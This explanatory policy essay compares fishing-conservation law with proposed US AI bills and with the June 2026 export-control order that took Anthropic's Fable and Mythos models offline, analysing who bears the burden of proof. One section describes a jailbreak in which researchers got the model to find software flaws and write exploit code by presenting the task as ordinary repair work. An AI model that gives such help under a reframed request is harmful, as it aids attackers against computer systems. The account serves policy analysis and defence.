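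Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it on the first day of 2027, most of its duties would start in July 2028, and developers might have replaced their models several times by then. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Jacobs describes this power as one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". For the first 18 months, the government would therefore have to show danger to stop a model, and the developer would not have to show that it met a standard until after that.

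None of the three is close to passing. SAFE's sponsors have circulated its text for comment but have not introduced it; Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the text. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors of all three will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress.

### Blocking first and arguing in court

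Senate leaders have been working on a different plan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a September Reuters report on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the plan, developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Unlike the three December proposals, the plan would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text.

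A right to sue does not by itself settle who bears the burden of proof in court. When Congress sets no other test, American judges usually ask whether an agency's decision was arbitrary, and they leave scientific judgments largely to the agency. The arbitrators in the sandeel case similarly required only a rational link between the scientific advice and the closure. Under this test, a company would have to show that the government had reasoned badly, and proof that its model was probably safe might not be enough. If Congress instead told judges to decide the question afresh, the government would have to convince them that the model was dangerous.

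The details of a bill can leave the government less able to stop a dangerous model than it would be with no bill. In June, Anthropic proposed a system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. This could happen if a statute required the government to make certain findings before it acted, because officials can now use other means, such as the export controls they used against two Anthropic models in June.

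### When the evaluator runs out of time

A deadline can implicitly shift the burden of proof. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reprints it with a critique of each provision. Under the blueprint, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI did not finish within a fixed period because it lacked staff, equipment or time, the developer could "deploy without penalty".

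The developer would still decide whether to release the model even if CAISI finished its evaluation on time, but customers, investors and courts would know what CAISI had found. If the evaluation finished late, they would not have those findings on the day of release. Khan observes that the rule would constrain developers least when the agency was most overloaded, which "inverts the usual precautionary logic". She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

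A deadline is useful because without one an agency can keep a model off the market indefinitely by doing nothing, and the developer cannot easily contest a decision the agency has not made. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its customers.

American drug law once had the same default as OpenAI's. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration stepped in. The company that wanted to sell thalidomide in the United States applied in September 1960. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each time the 60 days started over. She had no proof that the drug caused birth defects. Doctors abroad established the link in late 1961, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. Later that year, Congress reversed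 the default and required companies to wait for approval.

Kelsey could keep withholding approval because the review period began only once the application was complete. An AI law could likewise start the review period only once the developer had supplied everything the evaluator needed. Otherwise a company could answer questions slowly and release its model when the period ended.

The earlier losses of 9 and 1 show when automatic permission makes sense. Suppose the evaluator would reach the right answer with one more month, and a month's wait costs a harmless model a tenth of its value. If *p* is the probability that the model is harmful, releasing it now has an expected loss of 9*p*, and waiting has an expected loss of 0.1 × (1 − *p*). Waiting is better when

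*p* > 0.1 / 9.1, or about 1.1%.

Suppose the evaluator is so short of staff that it has only a one-in-four chance of finishing in any month. It will need four months on average, which raises the expected loss from waiting to about 0.4 × (1 − *p*) and the threshold to 0.4/9.4, or about 4.3%. A slow evaluator weakens the case for making developers wait. But automatic permission is still right only for models that are very unlikely to do harm, and an evaluator that has not finished may be unable to tell which those are.

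If an agency can examine 20 models a year and developers submit 30, automatic permission lets ten through unexamined every year. If every model must wait to be examined, the backlog reaches 20 after two years, and a model submitted then waits a year. Only more capacity or fewer submissions would avoid both outcomes. OpenAI suggests setting thresholds for when a new version of an approved model needs another evaluation, which would reduce submissions. A developer could try to stay below the threshold by making many small changes, so the agency would have to count them together.

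### Staff, money and tests that do not exist yet

The June House draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the summary by Rep. Trahan's office. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. If each released ten models a year, CAISI would have at most $2 million per model, and only if it spent nothing on its other work. She writes that running tests takes relatively little computing, and that it is harder to hire people whom AI companies can pay much more and to build secure facilities for classified work.

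Private organizations could do some of this work, as MONITOR and FRONTIER propose. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensing such organizations because the necessary tests do not exist. Researchers can learn a great deal by probing a model, but they cannot say when they have done enough to call it safe. A few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, now do the best outside work with whatever access they can negotiate. The piece argues that licensing would attract money and talent to the field.

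Khan replies that governments usually turn to private assessors when there are too many cases for officials to handle. With about five developers, the government could do the work itself, perhaps sooner, and without the conflict of interest created when a company pays its own auditor. The July FRONTIER bill addressed that conflict by requiring Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the new industry was still independent. But a bill can fund a government evaluator and still leave it weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the July version for giving the work to an official whom the Commerce Secretary could appoint without Senate confirmation, and for never mentioning CAISI.

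Both sides accept that the tests are immature, so who does the testing matters less at first than what happens by default when there is no good test. MONITOR would keep models off the market, while OpenAI's plan would allow their release with a weak report. Demand for auditors is also rising while there are still few of them. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

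Despite the gaps, supporters of binding rules oppose leaving decisions to companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organizations wrote to Senate leaders in September that the government should set mandatory standards and require independent audits (ARI, 2026). They cited the summer's incidents with AI agents and argued that voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) makes a similar argument from experience with social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves.

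The organizations also warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weak federal ones. According to Khan, that could happen by accident if Congress overrode the state laws at once but CAISI needed years to develop its tests. In the meantime, developers would have no duty to disclose or prove anything, because SB 53 would no longer apply and there would be no working replacement.

### Who counts as small

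Industry critics objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data. The sponsors of FRONTIER tried to address such complaints by sparing small firms. In July they defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), they also tied the heavier duties to how much a developer and its affiliates had spent on AI over the previous 36 months. The Office of Rep. Obernolte presented the bill as a way for developers to avoid "unnecessary federal red tape".

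Most startups would never come near these limits, so the burden falls on the few that grow into them. Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the point where a young company becomes a frontier developer, and says the effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. A company that had just spent most of its money on one large training run could then need auditors, lawyers and several more months before it could earn anything.

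As computing gets cheaper, the limits also cover different developers and models. If the price of computing falls by a third each year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $30 million in three years. A limit based on operations will therefore apply to smaller and smaller companies. A limit based on spending will exempt much more powerful models, because after three years $100 million will pay for more than three times as many operations. A law that uses both limits, as SB 1047 eventually did, exempts a developer that is below either one.

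None of these limits covers a small, cheap model with one dangerous skill, such as designing viruses, an objection Newsom raised in 2024. The EU can cover a general-purpose model below its threshold, but the Commission has to show that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the largest ones. A narrow biology tool might not count as general-purpose at all, and then its developer would have nothing to rebut.

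## The June 2026 order that cut off two Anthropic models

Congress had passed none of these bills when the US government first forced a company to withdraw a frontier model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, to two models that Anthropic had launched that week. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order that explicitly did not authorize any licensing of AI models.

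### A voluntary review of up to 30 days

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company let only a handful of organizations use it. The order's full text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to prepare classified tests of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early access to models. The head of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom officials and developers would choose together.

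A developer could decline the review and still release its model, so the order put no burden of proof on anyone. Section 3 ended with a statement that nothing in it authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

This promise limited only what agencies could do under that section, and a later clause preserved their existing powers under other laws. Another clause denied anyone a right to enforce the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a license under an older statute, and a developer could not use the promise to stop it.

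### Three days on the market

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, almost two months before the framework was due. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public, and Anthropic fitted it with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind.

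Anthropic said its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. However, the company had warned that narrower ones were bound to exist. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Other sources said officials had made clear that it would be the first test case for the new executive order.

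Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws by presenting the task as ordinary repair work, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little commercial reason to invent a problem.

The government learned of the report and contacted Anthropic on Friday, June 12. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two accounts of what happened. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source at the company said it was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and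 by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before providing either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Bloomberg's account of the letter carried by News Times, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and that the requirement would stay in force "until further notice".

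Under the order, American citizens and permanent residents could keep using the models in the United States. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. If it had left Fable running for American accounts, a Canadian visitor using one of them could have put the company in breach.

Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address a jailbreak, which works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the letter would have cut off British and Japanese security teams but left millions of Americans with access to the flawed model. The restriction makes more sense if the worry was foreign spies, although a spy can use an American's account.

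The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that this might have kept some of the researchers needed to fix the model from using it.

### Two accounts of one jailbreak

Lutnick warned in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. But he gave no evidence that they had, and he didn't explain what the models would let them do. The administration's case has to be pieced together from statements by unnamed officials and by David Sacks, a presidential adviser and Trump's former AI czar. The opposing account comes from Anthropic itself and from people close to it.

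| Point in dispute | Administration | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 | It exposed a few minor flaws that were already known |
| Could other models do the same? | No public answer | Yes, including GPT-5.5 and several weaker models |
| What evidence did the company receive? | A trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak | Verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak |
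| Did the company refuse to act? | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would neither fix the flaw nor withdraw the model | It never refused to fix anything |

An official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The two sides disagreed about whether Amodei had been hard to reach that Friday. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

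In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, Anthropic called the evidence too thin to justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, since it had recently filed for a stock market listing after investors valued it at more than $900 billion. But some of its claims were specific enough for others to check. It later reported that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration that had alarmed the government, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

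The company also had outside support. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, examined the technique. According to Kahn (2026), she found it easy to use but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

This is fairly good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report added little to what attackers could already do, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak as a whole added little. Officials said that five other companies had found the jailbreak and that it gave access to everything Mythos could do. If it did give that access, a tester who stopped after a few simple flaws would have seen only part of what it made possible. Anthropic denied that the jailbreak exposed any ability unique to Mythos, and the administration published nothing to show that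 it did.

If we assume, as before, that a harmful model causes a loss of 9 and that temporarily shutting down a harmless one causes a loss of 0.1, the earlier formula gives very different thresholds for the two accounts. If attackers could not get the same help elsewhere, a shutdown is worthwhile at any probability of harm above about 1%. If other models would let them do 95% of the damage anyway, the shutdown prevents a loss of only 0.45, and the threshold rises to about 18%. Officials could therefore justify acting on a slight suspicion if they believed Sacks's version, but they needed considerably stronger grounds if they believed Anthropic's.

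Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That follows if the standard was that a model must have no jailbreaks at all, because testers have found ways around every developer's safeguards. The administration never announced a standard, and it may have had a less demanding one in mind, such as that a model exceptionally good at hacking must not be easy to jailbreak.

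Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to request the "evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision, the test reports, and a list of other models with similar abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the requirement and who would decide.

Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the order. Hostility may have made officials less patient, but it probably does not explain the whole episode. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and two weeks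 later the administration asked OpenAI to hold back a model too.

### A license requirement sent by letter

An exporter can normally look up in published regulations whether it needs a license. The Commerce Department can also privately tell a single company, with immediate effect, that it needs one for a particular kind of transaction, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The department has fairly regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the lawyer Brian Egan describes the method as familiar but the breadth as unprecedented, because the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

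Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. The first is a regulation on military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, so it is a poor fit for an order that also covered Canadians. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

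Both provisions apply only if something is exported, and it is doubtful whether a foreigner's use of a hosted model counts as an export. American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Release has usually meant handing over the technology itself, such as a program's source code, but a Fable customer sends questions and receives answers without ever seeing the weights. In 2016 the department explained that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

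The department could reply that enough of a model's answers amount to its technology. In distillation, a rival developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay counters with an analogy. A skilled engineer can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

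Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a dangerous answer is controlled technology if it contains information needed to build cyberattack tools. The user plainly receives the answer, so the problem of release disappears. But this argument supports banning only dangerous answers, and Lutnick had banned all answers, even a contract summary for a Japanese lawyer. To defend a ban that broad, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the fact in dispute.

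The rules apply most clearly to model weights, so the letter's legal basis was strongest where it covered foreign employees who worked directly with them. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face. The Harvard essay, written after more of the letter had become public, described its legal basis as "novel and uncertain".

### Who could review the order

Anthropic could apply for a license through a procedure Lutnick set out, but it would have had to persuade the department that had just imposed the ban, without knowing what standard to meet. The models would have stayed off in the meantime. The department's rules also allow an appeal to one of its senior officials, but this does not normally suspend a decision.

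Courts had less power to review the order than they have over most regulations, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the law that usually lets judges ask whether an agency acted arbitrarily. A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but has little chance of getting a judge to weigh the evidence about a jailbreak. Under the 1958 fishing convention, by contrast, a coastal state could act first but then had to defend its science before neutral experts.

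Legion LegalTech, which builds software for lawyers, sued the US government on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports its argument that the government had gone beyond the export-control statute. Anthropic negotiated instead, and its technical staff met officials almost daily. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

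### What Anthropic changed and what it promised

The first concession came on June 26, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to resume supplying Mythos 5 without a license to organizations on an approved list. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that his department had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", the danger of their reaching the wrong users. He also said the company had committed to "protocols and standards" but did not elaborate on them, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). According to The State of AI, he kept the right to change the list at any time and to bring back the license requirement.

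So the version with fewer safeguards returned before the one with more. This makes sense if the danger was misuse by the public, because the government had approved each organization on the list.

The department lifted all the controls on June 30, and the public got Fable back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Moussouris had predicted something like this when she wrote that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

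Anthropic also made several promises for the future:

- It would give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, for testing before broad release.
- It would notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would assign staff and computing to joint research.
- It would help develop a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

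Anthropic started drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The first criterion measures marginal risk. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. If Moussouris was right about how easy the technique was, it would score higher on the third. Anthropic did not propose a score at which a government should shut a model down, so the scale could have helped organize the argument in June but would not have settled it.

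The dispute continued after the controls were lifted. Anthropic still maintained that the technique had allowed only routine defensive work. It also reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the company reported this accurately, the finding was awkward for the department because the old safeguards were in place on June 12, although strong safeguards can still have one serious weakness.

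No neutral body ruled on the evidence, and the patch doesn't show who was right, since Anthropic had good reason to make it whether the flaw was serious or trivial. Lutnick wrote only that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) says the department "never explained" the controls.

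In its first statement, Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for such a power, with protection against political favoritism, in an essay published days before the letter arrived.

### GPT-5.6 and a license that nobody calls a license

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Instead, it released the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called this "bad news" in a public post. According to RANE (2026), the company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". It received permission for a broad launch on July 8, 12 days after the planned date.

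Officials made their request to OpenAI without sending a letter or invoking a statute. But OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose two products in an afternoon, and a request from officials who can do that is hard to decline. OpenAI now had to satisfy the government, by a standard that neither of them published, and the government no longer had to show a court or the public that GPT-5.6 was dangerous.

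On June 26, the day of the limited release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the executive order had in effect established an involuntary system of preapproval. Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, expanded on this argument in August in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He wrote that the government now decided what standards a model must meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it, so its steps together amounted to a license even though no single step created one. He also described a hypothetical abuse in which officials working under an unpublished framework give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee, possibly without anyone else finding out.

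The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) refers to a "de facto" licensing system and lists what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments. The last question matters for safety as well as diplomacy because UK AISI was among those that tested Fable before its launch.

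Several points count against Conner's view. OpenAI's delay was short, the published order still makes participation voluntary, two cases in one month are a small sample, and Conner himself accepts that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos. But Conner is right in practice, because a developer planning a release cares mostly about what happens if it ignores a request, and in June it learned that the government might shut its model down the same day. The arrangement is also harder to satisfy than the licensing in the pending MONITOR Act, because an applicant for a license can at least find out that it needs one and how to apply.

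### The bill for 18 days

The order harmed customers first. Legion told the court that it had lost the main tool for developing its products "instantaneously", and that it could never recover the ground it lost to competitors. It was an American company, but some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada, so it would have had trouble even if Anthropic could have checked nationality. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion's description of the harm as "existential", though as the plaintiff Legion had reason to stress the harm. Most customers could still use Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect.

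Security teams lost a tool that helped them find flaws before attackers did. Axios reported that losing the two models had stunted allied countries' cyber capabilities. Some of the damage may outlast the order. Experts quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) feared that developers would remove useful abilities from future models to avoid a similar order. Fable's more easily triggered classifier was a small step in that direction.

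Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the models because of their nationality, though none had been accused of wrongdoing. Rozenshtein warned that such controls, if they lasted, would make it very hard for American developers to attract the foreign researchers they depend on. Anthropic lost sales and goodwill while it was preparing to sell shares, and other developers had to consider building nationality checks that they might never need. The government did not announce compensation for the employees or the companies.

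If the danger was real, the public had already borne part of the risk during the three days Fable was on sale before the letter. The shutdown then protected people only from whatever Fable alone could do, because GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and other models that could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's tests, stayed available throughout.

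## How the fishing and AI cases compare, and who pays for uncertainty

In June 2026, Anthropic and its customers bore the consequences of the government's doubts, because two models stayed offline while officials decided whether to allow them. Under other fishing and AI rules, the consequences of uncertainty fall on other people.

| Case | Who must show what | How strong the evidence must be | Who judges | What happens meanwhile | Who bears the cost |
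|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome 1955, in the common account | Coastal state: overfishing | Proof | Not stated | Boats fish | Coastal state |
| Rome 1955, in fact | Nobody; the conference only gave advice | Harm, or likely harm | The countries concerned, by agreement | Boats fish | Coastal state |
| North Pacific convention, 1952 | For listed stocks, in effect Japan: that a condition no longer holds | "Reasonably satisfies" | Three governments, unanimously | Japan stays out | Japanese crews |
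| Geneva convention, 1958 | Coastal state: urgent need, science, equal treatment | "Appropriate scientific findings" | Five outside experts | Coastal state's measures apply | Fleets |
| Driftnets, 1989 | Governments that want the nets: acceptable impact | "Statistically sound analysis" | Other governments | Boats fish until a deadline, then stop | Fleets |
| Central Arctic, 2018 | Governments that want to fish: enough fish | Not fixed | Ten parties, by consensus | No commercial fishing | Governments, for research |
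| Sandeels, 2025 | EU: serious flaws in the UK's science | Flaws that would change the results | Three arbitrators | Grounds stay closed | Mostly Danish boats |
| Open weights in the US | Whoever wants a limit: added harm | Not set | Nobody yet | Developers publish | The public, if harm follows |
| Affirmative safety (proposed) | Developer: risk below a limit | For example, 1 in 100,000 | Regulator | Model stays unreleased | Developer and would-be users |
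| California's SB 53 | Developer: what precautions it takes | Disclosure only | State officials and courts | Developer releases | The public, if harm follows |
| EU AI Act | Commission: grounds for a restriction | "Necessary and appropriate" | Commission, then courts | Model stays on sale | Provider, for tests; the public, if harm follows |
| Order against Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic: whatever would earn a license | Not published | Commerce Department | Models go offline | Anthropic and its customers |

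The party with the burden of proof is not always the one harmed by waiting. Under the 1958 convention, the coastal state had the burden of proof, but waiting harmed the foreign boats.

### Two ways to carry the fishing rule over

In the common account of Rome, boats could fish until the coastal state proved overfishing. When the question is whether to release a model, the developer resembles the fleet, because it wants to start something that may harm others, and the public resembles the coastal state. The fishing rule would let the developer release the model and keep it available until somebody proved harm, which is roughly what the technology companies asked for in their July letter on open weights.

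When the question is who may use an existing model, the people who want access, such as a Canadian programmer or a Japanese security team, are in the position of the fishing fleet. The government or company that shuts them out is in the position of the coastal state. The same rule would then require that government or company to give its reasons before refusing anyone.

A person can consistently reject the rule for releasing a model but accept it for access to one. A dangerous model may harm people everywhere, and its developer knows more about it than they do. Giving one more customer access usually adds little danger, and only the party refusing access knows its reasons.

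The duty to give reasons need not require proof of danger. A rational link between the evidence and the refusal, as in the sandeel case, might be enough, and officials could show secret evidence to a judge in private. The duty fits governments better than companies, which are normally free to choose their customers. The case for imposing it on a company is stronger when its customers have no comparable model to turn to.

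The June order mixed the decision about release with the decision about access. The jailbreak was a reason to reconsider the release, but the order restricted access by nationality. With open weights, the two decisions are the same, because a developer that publishes the weights gives everyone permanent access.

### Which facts should decide the default

Letting an activity go ahead is safer when people can undo the damage. The stock in the earlier fishing example recovered in the third year after fishing stopped, but Newfoundland's northern cod took 32 years to support even a small commercial fishery again. Switching off a hosted model prevents further harm but does not undo harm already done, and nobody can recall published weights.

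Gradual damage gives officials time to change their policy. The coastal state in the example needed six seasons of surveys, but it was measuring the same stock throughout. OpenAI put three leading models on general release between July and November 2026, so nobody will collect six years of data on one of them while it is still the latest. Some AI harms, such as fraud, build up gradually in the records, but an engineered pandemic would not.

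According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would let the government act against a model only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. That test would have done little to protect cod, which declined over many years. It is also a poor test for open weights, because the danger may become imminent only after the developer has published them.

The party that holds the data should usually have to produce it. A coastal state can send out its own survey ship, but outsiders see only as much of a closed model's training and internal use as its developer allows. Incidents are also hard to observe. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that many companies need not report AI incidents, and that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI. When a customer is refused access, the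 party refusing it holds the key information, because the customer cannot answer a suspicion it has not been told about.

It also matters whether the activity has begun, as the driftnet and Arctic bans showed. People plan around a model once they have it, so the same evidence may justify holding a model back but not withdrawing it. A legislature that wants developers to carry the burden of proof should therefore impose it before release.

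When a party profits from excluding others, its case for exclusion needs closer checking. American salmon canneries gained when Japanese boats stayed out of Bristol Bay. Members of the International Law Commission saw the danger of exclusion for profit while drafting fishing rules. According to United Nations records, Faris Bey el-Khouri said that a conservation agreement should not create "a monopoly over a certain area of the high seas", and F. V. García Amador was concerned about agreements "prompted by motives of gain". American AI developers would also gain from a ban on Chinese open models, and established developers would gain from tests that newcomers cannot afford. Their warnings may still be right, but someone without a stake should examine them.

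### Where fish and models differ

Once one boat lands a fish, no other boat can catch it, whereas millions of people can use the same model without wearing it out. The abstention principle, which kept newcomers away from a fully used stock, therefore has no counterpart for models. A hosted service can run short of computing power, but its owner can raise the price or buy more chips. Conservation is thus never a reason to refuse someone a model, and whoever wants to refuse has to point to harm that the person might do to others with it.

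Fish stocks also exist whether or not anyone fishes them, while somebody has to pay to train a model. If developers expect long delays, they may never build the next one. Fishing bans do harm too. According to the United Nations record, a speaker at the 1958 Geneva conference called fish "both perishable and renewable" and warned that early restrictions would deprive people of protein. A model is perishable in the sense that rivals soon overtake it. But unlike an unreleased model, fish left in the sea can breed, which partly makes up for the delay.

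AI developers have less reason for restraint than fishing fleets, whose own catches eventually shrink if they overfish. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable AI, while most of the risk falls on people who had no choice in the matter.

Finally, governments can divide a healthy stock's safe catch, 100 tonnes a year in the earlier example, among fleets. Dangerous model weights have no safe quantity to divide, because anyone who gets one copy can make more. The number of users can matter when a company hosts the model, because it can start with a few customers and watch what they do.

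### One model released in two ways

The threshold formula shows how much the form of release matters. In an example with invented figures, a company can wait six months for tests that will settle whether its new model is dangerous. If the model is harmless, the wait costs $2 billion in lost benefits. If it is dangerous, publishing the weights leads to $100 billion of damage, while a hosted version does $5 billion of damage before the staff notice and switch it off.

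| | Open weights | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from releasing a dangerous model (*L*) | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Loss from delaying a harmless one (*G*) | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Wait if the chance of danger is above *G* / (*G* + *L*) | 2% | 29% |
| Expected loss from release now, at a 10% chance of danger | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Expected loss from waiting, at the same chance | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |

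At a 10% chance of danger, the company should open the service and keep the weights private. Opening the service strengthens the case for withholding the weights, because most customers can use the service instead. If the delay then costs only the people who need the weights, say $0.5 billion in total, and publishing a dangerous model's weights would add $95 billion of damage, the chance of danger that justifies waiting falls to about 0.5%.

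The 29% threshold depends on the off switch working in time. If one customer could do the full $100 billion of damage before anyone noticed, the threshold for hosting the model would be 2%, the same as for releasing the weights. If there were a 5% chance that thieves would copy a dangerous model's weights, the expected damage from hosting it would rise to $9.75 billion and the threshold would fall to 17%.

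Given the same figures, whoever refuses access should have to give reasons. If the hosted service has a million customers, turning one away at random prevents on average $5,000 of damage if the model is dangerous, or $500 if there is a 10% chance that it is. Many businesses would lose more than that without the model. Refusal makes sense when there is evidence that a particular customer is much more dangerous than the others.

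### Making developers pay for harm

A government can also allow a release and make the developer pay if it goes wrong. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to prove that the model caused the harm, which is hard if nobody knows that an attacker used AI.

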